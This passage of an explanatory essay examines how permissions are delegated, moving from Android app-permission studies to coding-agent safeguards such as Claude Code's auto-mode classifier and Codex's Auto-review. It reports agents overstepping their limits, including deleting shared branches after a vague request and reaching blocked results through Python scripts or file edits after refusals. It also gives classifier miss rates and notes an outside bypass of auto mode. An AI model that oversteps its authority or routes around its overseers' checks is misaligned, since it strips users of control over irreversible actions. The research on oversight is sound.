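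For bioweapons, the harm from an error matters far more than the effort of judging each case. Suppose a flat ban blocks one harmless request in a hundred, costing €50 each time, while case-by-case judgement lets through one attack in a million requests, costing €1 billion. On average, the ban costs 50 cents per request and judgement costs €1,000. Hart's remark about killing also applies here. There are hardly any circumstances in which we would want the model to help, so a ban prejudges very little.

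OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, makes a similar distinction. In the September 2025 version, neither developers nor users can override the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on contributing to catastrophic risks. Developers and users can change many other instructions, and a model can set aside the weakest ones, called guidelines, when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Most choices therefore depend on what particular people ask for and on the model's estimate of what they meant.

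Even the firmest prohibitions have an open texture. A model that must never give "meaningful" assistance with a bioweapons attack still has to decide whether explaining how anthrax survives in soil counts, and the answer may depend on whether the user is a vet, a student or someone who has just asked how to spread it.

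## Smartphone app permissions

Phone owners set app permissions by tapping answers to questions written by the operating system's developer, so they don't have to draft rules themselves. The phone then applies each answer to thousands of later requests that the owner never sees. Because phones can log these requests, researchers can compare what people agreed to in advance with what they wanted later, which is much harder to do with living wills.

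### One list at installation

Early versions of Android, Google's operating system for phones, asked users to approve an app's access only once, just before installation. Android 2.2 defined 134 types of access, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and called each one a permission. After pressing "Download", the user saw a list of the permissions the app requested. She could accept the whole list or cancel the installation, so she couldn't install a game that requested access to her contacts without granting that access.

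In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people used the list of permissions. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them install an app. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Of the people in the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed.

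The survey also showed each person three warnings from the list and asked what each one allowed an app to do. Only 3% of people got all three right. The system confused even experts. After writing a question about the camera permission, the researchers discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission, which changed the correct answer.

Some people did use the permissions list. Most survey respondents said they had rejected an app at least once because of its permissions, and 20% of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Reviews might warn people about an app that sends expensive text messages, which nobody wants, but they help less when users disagree about what is acceptable.

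Even a careful reader learned only what an app could do, not when or why it would. An app that asks for location might use it to find nearby restaurants or to track its user for advertisers. In earlier research by Serge Egelman and colleagues, people who saw a location request without context were as likely to take it as a sign of useful features as of an invasion of privacy.

### What apps did with their access

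In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how apps used the permissions people had granted them. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, over 100,000 per person per day. During 75% of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running, and during 60% the screen was off.

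Many of these requests were harmless, such as checking for an internet connection, so the researchers looked more closely at access to location, browser history and text messages. Apps obtained this data 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often for a phone to prompt the user each time. People also had little chance to notice the access. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually worked out the phone's location in other ways, such as from nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi networks, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

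The phones also took occasional screenshots when apps requested these kinds of data. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had requested, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data. One person said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." In about a third, they considered the data private, whether or not the app needed it.

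The participants may have misjudged what the apps needed. An alarm clock app, for example, might use location to adjust to a new time zone. Wijesekera and colleagues accept that people might have allowed more if they had understood more. They cite a study of iPhones in which people were more likely to agree to a request when the developer had added an explanation. But developers want people to agree, so we can't tell how much the explanations informed people and how much they merely persuaded them.

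Two standard questionnaires about privacy concerns did not predict how much each person would block. The study had only 36 participants and could easily have missed a modest link, but the result is a reason to be wary of replacing specific answers with a general statement such as "I care about my privacy". The "values history" form of living will has a similar weakness.

### Contextual integrity

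The researchers based their study on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects him to tell a specialist, but not her employer. The information is the same in both cases, so the doctor cannot decide whether to share it using only a rule about "medical information." He also has to consider who would receive it, in what role, and in what setting.

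By the time of the study, iPhones prompted users for access to location, contacts or photos when an app first tried to use them. Android adopted this approach, known as ask-on-first-use, in version 6.0. This improves on the list because someone who has just tapped "restaurants near me" can see why the app would use her location, and she can refuse without giving up the app.

But the phone applies her answer whenever the same app wants the same type of data. In the notation used earlier, her permission is P(action, situation), but the phone stores only the action. She agreed to let the app use her location to find a restaurant, and the phone also lets it read her location at 2 AM to choose advertisements. In one of the 2015 screenshots, a participant was playing Solitaire when the music app Spotify requested a scan of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is. Even if he would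 have allowed the scan while choosing a song, he might not have allowed it while playing Solitaire.

Participants in that study would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from visible apps. Other parts of the setting matter too. Wu, Logas and colleagues (2025) questioned 44 people over four weeks about particular apps and permissions, and found that their concern varied with where they were and what they were doing.

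### How often the first answer holds

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) examined how much this matters in a study of 131 people who used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants reported on the phone whether they would have allowed one request that an app had just made. The researchers could then compare each person's first answer about an app and a type of data with their later answers about the same pair.

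They divided people into two groups. "Defaulters", 53% of the total, refused either less than a tenth of requests or more than nine-tenths. "Contextuals", the other 47%, were in between. The table gives the share of answers that each system would have matched for the median user:

| System | Everyone | Defaulters | Contextuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 25% | 6% | 44% |
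| Apply the first answer | 85% | 93% | 64% |

For about half of users, a single early answer to a permission request is a good guide to their later choices, so they hardly need to be asked again. For the rest, it is wrong more than a third of the time.

The Contextuals' 64% match rate alone doesn't show that they changed their answers because the context had changed, as their name suggests. Someone who refused a quarter of requests at random would match her first answer 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Better evidence that context mattered is that the Contextuals' refusals depended on whether the app was visible, while the Defaulters' showed no significant difference. Yet asking separately about visible and invisible use would not have improved the Contextuals' match rate, which stayed at 64%. If context explains most of their changes, it must include much more than visibility.

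Real phones probably do worse than these figures suggest. The researchers counted only requests that exposed sensitive data, but Android 6.0 could also prompt the user when an app was just checking whether the phone had a GPS sensor. In their earlier data, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. A user might therefore allow a harmless check, and the phone would treat her answer as consent for the app to access sensitive data.

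The participants' answers also had no effect on their phones, which may be why they wanted to refuse 60% of requests. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks as they made real decisions, and the participants accepted 84% of requests. The requests differed between the studies. Over half of the questions in Wijesekera's study concerned Wi-Fi information, and many concerned apps in the background, while a real first request often comes when someone is trying to use the app. A real refusal may also stop a feature from working. Some of Wijesekera's participants would probably have reversed their refusals if that had happened, and some people in the 2017 study probably accepted requests just to get on with what they were doing.

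### Predicting the next answer

Wijesekera and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that sorted requests into "allow" and "deny". It used the type of data, the time of day, whether the app was visible, which other app the person was using, and how often she had refused similar requests.

Using only other people's answers, the classifier was right 67% of the time for the median user and 56% for Contextuals, which is worse than applying the user's own first answer. Once it had also learned from 12 of the user's own answers, about as many as ask-on-first-use would have collected, its accuracy rose to 96.8%. That is an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 15.4% for ask-on-first-use.

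That average is largely due to the Defaulters, whom the classifier predicted almost perfectly after six answers. For Contextuals, the researchers report a 43% reduction in errors. Since the first answer was wrong about 35.5% of the time for this group, the classifier must still have been wrong about 20% of the time. Still, the reduction shows that some of their apparent inconsistency followed a pattern and was not just wavering.

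The classifier was unsure of at least some predictions for ten people, all of them Contextuals. Its median accuracy was 60% for them and 98% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that these people may have been answering at random or responding to something the phone didn't record, but had no data to tell which. More measurements would help only in the second case. Asking these users about every uncertain request isn't practical, because the classifier was unsure about 17.6% of its decisions for them on average. At one sensitive request every 15 seconds, that would mean a question every 85 seconds. The researchers propose asking such people fewer questions and accepting more mistakes.

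They also assume that apps won't try to fool the classifier. A company that knew people approved more requests from visible apps could wait until the user opened its app and then collect everything it wanted. The 96.8% might soon fall once the companies that profit from the data learned how the classifier worked.

### Deciding when someone asks

Home computers get far fewer requests for private files than phones get for location, so their owners could more realistically decide on each request as it arrives. Interviews reported in *Access control for home data sharing* (Mazurek, Arsenault and colleagues, 2010) suggested that people need to be able to do this. The people interviewed had complicated ideas about who should see which of their files, and setting rules beforehand was often not enough. They improvised their own protections, which did not always work.

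In 2011, Michelle Mazurek and colleagues tested reactive access control, in which a person who tries to open a file without permission triggers a request to its owner, who decides whether to allow it. Participants used a simulated version for a week. Their decisions depended on the situation and changed over time, in ways that would be hard to write into conventional rules. The researchers concluded that the results strengthened the case for letting people at home set some of their rules this way.

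Mazurek's team also found clear disadvantages, though they did not think them insurmountable. Some follow from the design. If a daughter needs a document at midnight and her father is asleep, she has to wait. If he doesn't want to share it, he has to refuse her request, which may be more awkward than having set a rule months earlier. To avoid that awkwardness, people may approve requests they would have forbidden in advance, so a decision made at the time is not always closer to what the owner wants.

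Owners can also combine the two methods. *Toward strong, usable access control for shared distributed data*, by Mazurek, Liang and colleagues, presents Penumbra, a file system in which people write rules using labels. Alice can let Bob see every photo she has labelled "Hawaii", including ones she hasn't taken yet. She doesn't need to foresee each photo, because she already knows she is happy for Bob to see her holiday. A summary of related work on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that users were enthusiastic about setting rules with labels and could do so effectively.

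Such a rule is only as reliable as the labels it uses. If Malcolm is allowed to see Alice's Hawaii photos and can label her budget as one of them, he can read her budget. Penumbra prevents this with cryptographic signatures that show who applied each label. The manager's assistant has no such protection if she tells him to book any "flexible" fare and the airline decides which fares get that label.

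### Permissions that expire

Phones now let users limit how long a permission lasts as well as what it covers. On both iPhones and Android phones, a user can allow an app to access her location only while she is using the app, which builds one piece of context into the rule. She can also allow access once, so that the app has to ask again next time.

Android 11 introduced an automatic reset for forgotten permissions. Visontay and Jiang (2021), two Google engineers, explain that people with dozens of apps struggle to keep track of what they have allowed. According to the technology site 9to5Google, Android removes an app's access to things like the camera, contacts and location after at least three months without use. Google later extended the feature to phones running versions as old as Android 6.0.

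Not opening an app for three months is weak evidence that a user has changed her mind about its permissions. She may use a ski resort's app only in winter and still want it to have her location on the slopes. But she can undo a mistaken reset with a tap or two, while leaving the access in place could expose information she can never take back. An expiry date is therefore sensible even if nothing indicates what she now wants. It doesn't help with an app she opens every day and wishes she had refused access, because each use postpones the expiry.

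One-time access is better suited to that case, but the phone still needs a rule for what counts as one time. The blog post *Understanding Android’s One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025) describes a test in which its author allowed WhatsApp to use the microphone once, took a call and closed the app. When a different person called 30 to 60 seconds later, WhatsApp used the microphone without asking again. Only one person ran this test, though he could repeat the result. A short grace period would spare users from granting permission again after a dropped call, but it can also let an app use the microphone for a second conversation when the user meant to allow only one.

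A stricter definition would require users to approve more requests. That may be bearable for a microphone used for a few calls a day, but it would not work for location, which apps can request several times a minute. People who have to approve that many requests may stop reading them. This problem, known as approval fatigue, also arises with AI agents.

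## Permission rules, prompts and classifiers in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software project for a developer. If asked to fix a failing test, it may read a dozen files, edit two and run the test again. It does much of this through shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A phone app can request only the types of access that the phone's designers have defined, but a shell command can do almost anything the developer could do, including deleting the project.

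Claude Code is an unusually well-documented example, because Anthropic has published figures on how people use its permission system and how often its automatic checks fail.

### Rules, prompts and auto mode

Developers can write deny, ask and allow rules for Claude Code in advance. Each rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern, as *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) explains. For example, Bash(curl \*) covers any shell command that uses curl, a program for transferring data over the internet.

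If no rule allows an action, the program shows a prompt and waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the original default was to ask about every file change and every shell command. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" turns her answer about one command into a rule for later ones.

Auto mode, released in March 2026, replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder, since the developer can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which compares them with more than twenty block rules, such as one against overwriting a project's shared history. It then checks for exceptions, such as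 installing software the project already lists, and considers whether the user authorized the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

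Auto mode combines rule-based authorization with a classifier that has learned to infer intent. Many of its rules need interpretation, as legal standards do. For example, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) lists a rule against "mass modifying" files in cloud storage, so the classifier has to decide how many files count as "mass".

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. If people treat this setting like defaults in product configurators, many will keep it without having chosen it.

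### What developers did with prompts and rules

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts about individual actions. The company had reported 93% in March. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The rules people wrote were also broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node to run anything. These appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote an almost unlimited one. An interpreter runs programs written in a particular language, so an agent allowed to run Python can delete or upload files by writing a Python program to do it.

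Sixty-two percent of users went further, either using the mode that skips prompts or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff using the company's coding agent, Codex, allowed all commands beginning with "python".

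Broad permission rules are clear instructions but poor evidence of what people want. A developer who allows all Python commands is probably tired of prompts about running her tests, and is unlikely to have decided that the agent may delete her database. Anthropic seems to agree, because auto mode sets broad rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier, even though the user explicitly allowed them. Narrow rules, such as one for code formatters, still apply.

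### Fatigue, indifference or harmless requests

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, a habit called approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate isn't enough to show this, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. In a sample of OpenAI's own work, the company's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received. A developer who read every prompt carefully and rejected only the dangerous ones might therefore approve more than 97%.

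The higher rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. A developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. She also has more information when she reviews a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the usual prompt shows only one line with the raw command. Someone who sees "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), can't tell what the script will do. That paper examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31.

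Developers' own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Some of this was due to hurry rather than fatigue. One interviewee said of a deadline three hours away, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference.

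General indifference to risk is a less convincing explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the others. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

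These developers seem to have cared more about the direction of the work than about individual commands. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's usage data, where experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. So a developer may have firm views about what the agent should build but hardly any about which commands it should use. That would also help explain why people reject so many plans.

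People do reject requests when the prompts are few and clear. Yan had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, approving or rejecting each of 18 actions described in plain language. They rejected about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond their instructions, such as reading private messages.

Another 35 people first wrote four rules each, covering spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, whereas many developers had written almost unlimited allow rules. Yet they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, mainly because they approved so many of the prompts. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, or perhaps they welcomed some actions that went beyond their instructions. All 31 who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, although nobody had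 asked the assistant to call.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic measured attention more directly by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which we can work out the rest:

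| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, so people who review prompts this way add almost nothing to the classifier's protection.

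Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five out of six did so even early in a session. Many may never have read the prompts closely or may not have understood them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who click fastest may get through the most prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

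The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Developers might look more carefully if their own database were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company hired by Anthropic found no successful attack in 720 attempts, but Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in small tests.

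The study's main limitation for delegation is that it measured vigilance rather than preference. Hardly anyone wants a clearly dangerous command to run, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong without knowing anything about the tester. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence about actions on which careful developers disagree. For example, one of the default rules blocks the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main version, because this bypasses review by colleagues. A developer who works alone has no colleagues to review the changes and may want the agent to send them directly.

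Developers seem to differ widely in how much autonomy they give their agents. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, differences between developers explained 28% of this variation, while differences between types of work explained 2%. Users can edit auto mode's rules, but one default list will not suit everyone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database. The users were working on their own projects, but they also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

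### Reading an approval too broadly

In March, Anthropic published two measures of the classifier's errors. One was how often it blocked 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work. The other was how often it missed 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier has two stages, a quick check and then a more careful one for anything the quick check flags:

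| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful stage reduces the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but lets more overreaching actions through. Even with both stages, most blocked actions may be harmless, because overreach is rare. If ten in every 10,000 actions overreached, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Blocking harmless actions is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

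The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 9% to 30%

The classifier might therefore miss between one in eleven and almost one in three overreaching actions. The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases, which came from sessions where an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

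In one case of overreach from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project, which can be stored on the developer's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on her own computer. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because such a vague request doesn't authorize an irreversible deletion.

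In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier let a dangerous action through, the classifier made the same kind of mistake as that agent. It identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed set of changes, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It might also take the user's approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

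An agent has to extend approvals to some new cases, or it would need separate permission to delete each branch. But it is hard to know how far to extend them. A user who lets an agent delete one branch whose work is already in the main project will probably accept the deletion of another like it. She may well object if the next branch contains a colleague's unfinished work, and the agent may not be able to tell from the branch's name whose work it is.

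The user may also not have thought about the server when she typed her request. If so, no classifier can answer the question from her words alone.

### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts written so that the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). One reason was that 37% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the usual tool for a cleanup was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still allowed 70% of those that went beyond the user's authority, and it blocked 32% of the legitimate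 ones.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests, whereas Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work. The researchers also tested the version available in the spring, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work. Still, the test suggests that auto mode is much less reliable when the user hasn't specified the limits of a task.

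Other actions are hard to judge because their effects depend on the project. Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove temporary files and rebuild her program, and it proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project determines what this deletes, so the same command might remove only temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that nobody can judge such a command from its text. A pattern in an allow rule therefore has the same limit as a stored phone permission, since it approves an action without accounting for the situation.

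Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. A language model then reviews what the command did and either keeps the changes or undoes them. The researchers compared this with auto mode on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool damaged the user's files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced its classifier. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode, 10.0% with Caper, and 19.7% when the agent ran every command without approval. Both systems used the same outside models for the agent and the reviewer, which makes the comparison fair, but the researchers did not test auto mode with Anthropic's own models.

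Caper can undo changes to local files but can't recall an email, so it has to block network access while it tries out a command. The method also still requires judging whether the user would accept the result. For example, a trial run can show that a command will delete eight branches, but not whether the user wants to keep them.

### OpenAI's Codex

Codex relies more on fixed boundaries. By default it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything outside those limits. In a mode called Auto-review, users can let a second AI agent answer these requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own work. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other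 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

OpenAI's reviewer correctly rejected 90.3% of a set of overreaching requests. Anthropic's classifier caught about 83%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI generated its cases artificially and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. OpenAI's reviewer also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so the agent can delete the wrong file in the chosen folder without approval.

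In Codex, a user can overrule a rejection, but only for that exact action and for one retry, according to OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review*. The reviewer receives the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that type of rejection. The approval's narrow scope prevents a hurried "yes" from becoming a general rule, though the user has to answer again if a similar request comes up.

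### Prohibitions without exceptions

Both companies also keep some decisions from depending on the classifier's judgement about intent. Claude Code checks deny rules before it consults the classifier, and Anthropic says they apply in every mode, including the one that skips prompts. An ordinary block rule in auto mode is weaker, because a developer's exception can override a block rule set by her employer. A company that never wants a command to run should therefore use a deny rule.

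Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should not approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A hard deny is less certain than a restriction enforced by the program, because the classifier still has to recognize the action, but the user's wording can't justify an exception.

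Such prohibitions work well when people already know what they want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the computer. Only 23% ruled out deletion entirely, presumably because deleting files is often part of the job. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving car company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and let the classifier judge the rest. One engineer goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

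A deny rule covers only the commands its author thought of. If a developer blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent may be able to delete them with a Python script instead. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. A developer who refuses to let an agent read her password file may object only to its reading that file, or may not want it to do anything that requires her password. In the first case the agent should look for another way to log in, and in the second it should stop.

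## Agents that infer what a user would permit

An agent that could predict the developer's answer would know whether to stop or look for another way to log in. Researchers have tried predicting such answers from a user's earlier decisions and those of similar people, and by working out from the user's instruction what the user was trying to protect.

### Predicting from earlier decisions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In a series of scenarios, the assistant requested data for a task, and participants chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, reprint part of the questionnaire, which is set in 2049. In one scenario, the user wants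 to pay her landlord $1,200, and the assistant asks to give the banking app data including her account number and password.

The table shows the answers for data that the task needed, in three of the eight areas of life the study covered and overall:

| Area | Always share | Never share | Ask me next time (either answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
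| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All eight areas | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

The questionnaire told participants that the assistant would learn their preferences so they would not have to decide on each request. Even so, they chose to be asked again next time in more than half of their answers. For every app, "share but ask next time" was at least three times as common as "refuse but ask next time", so most of these people were willing to share the data but wanted to be consulted again. When the assistant needed travel documents from cloud storage, for example, 56% of answers were to share but ask next time, and only 18% were to share always.

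Wu and colleagues then built a predictor with two parts. The first, OpenAI's language model o3-mini, received a description of the user (age, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy) and some of her past decisions. The second predicted her decisions from those of people who had answered like her, through collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. The researchers added the second part's high-confidence predictions to the language model's prompt as examples.

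The combined predictor correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions it had not seen. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of cases.

Even that overstates how many decisions the predictor could take over, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. Out of 1,000 requests, people would answer "always" or "never" to about 445. The predictor would be confident about roughly 115 of those and correct on about 109.

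We don't know what the predictor would do in the other 555 cases, where people wanted the assistant to ask again. It can only predict "share" or "don't share", and low confidence in a prediction doesn't reliably show that the user wants to be asked. Suppose the manager always approves sending her passport number to an airline but wants to approve it each time. A good predictor would predict her approval with high confidence, and an agent that acted on this prediction would never ask her.

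### How much the accuracy figures mean

Of the 7,563 decisions used to test the predictor, 5,244 were to share, so a program that always shared would be right 69.3% of the time. With no past decisions to go on, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to the predictor, because a program that always shares hands over everything people want to withhold, whereas the predictor with no history shared data in 31% of the cases where people refused. With the full history, it still shared 15% of the data that people had said never to share.

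The predictor was much more accurate when it had the user's past decisions. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% with the user's answers to one to four earlier scenarios, and to 85.1% with four to sixteen.

The predictor was most accurate where almost everyone agreed. It was right every time about fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details and 64% about employment details, on which participants were split almost evenly. A general rule would do nearly as well for fitness goals, but an agent needs to know the individual user's preferences for payment details. The predictor was mostly cautious about payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that people would always have allowed.

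The predictor also did badly with some people who had clear preferences. One participant mostly shared data about travel, health and the home but refused in finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about this person only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied what it had learned in one area to the others. An agent that finds a user hard to predict shouldn't conclude that she has no settled view.

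An accurate predictor can also reproduce users' mistakes. Some scenarios included data that the task did not need, and 97% of participants agreed to share such data at least once. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those approvals learns to share too much and scores higher for doing so.

### Consistent answers in one sitting

Wu and colleagues found that people's answers were often consistent within an area. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about the same share did so for smart-home devices, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

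Some of this consistency arises because people had little reason to object. Someone who approves 90% of requests at random will approve five in a row 59% of the time. The improvement in predictions from using past decisions is better evidence of real preferences. If people made up each answer from nothing, knowing a participant's first few answers would not help predict the rest. The study therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim that people construct their preferences when asked.

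The result doesn't rule out weaker versions of the claim. Participants finished in about 18 minutes, and Ariely's experiments showed that people can stay consistent for that long after an arbitrary start. The researchers had also asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand to make them cautious, and each request warned that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. Everyone saw the same wording, so we can't tell how many would have answered differently without the questions and warnings. No real data was at stake, and phone users accepted many more requests when refusing had consequences.

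A better test would have people answer two versions of the questionnaire a month apart, in random order. One version would include the warning, and the other would stress how much time sharing would save. The researchers could then train the predictor on people's first answers and test it on their second. If accuracy held up, the predictions would reflect something about the people as well as the questionnaire.

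### Predicting from a description of the person

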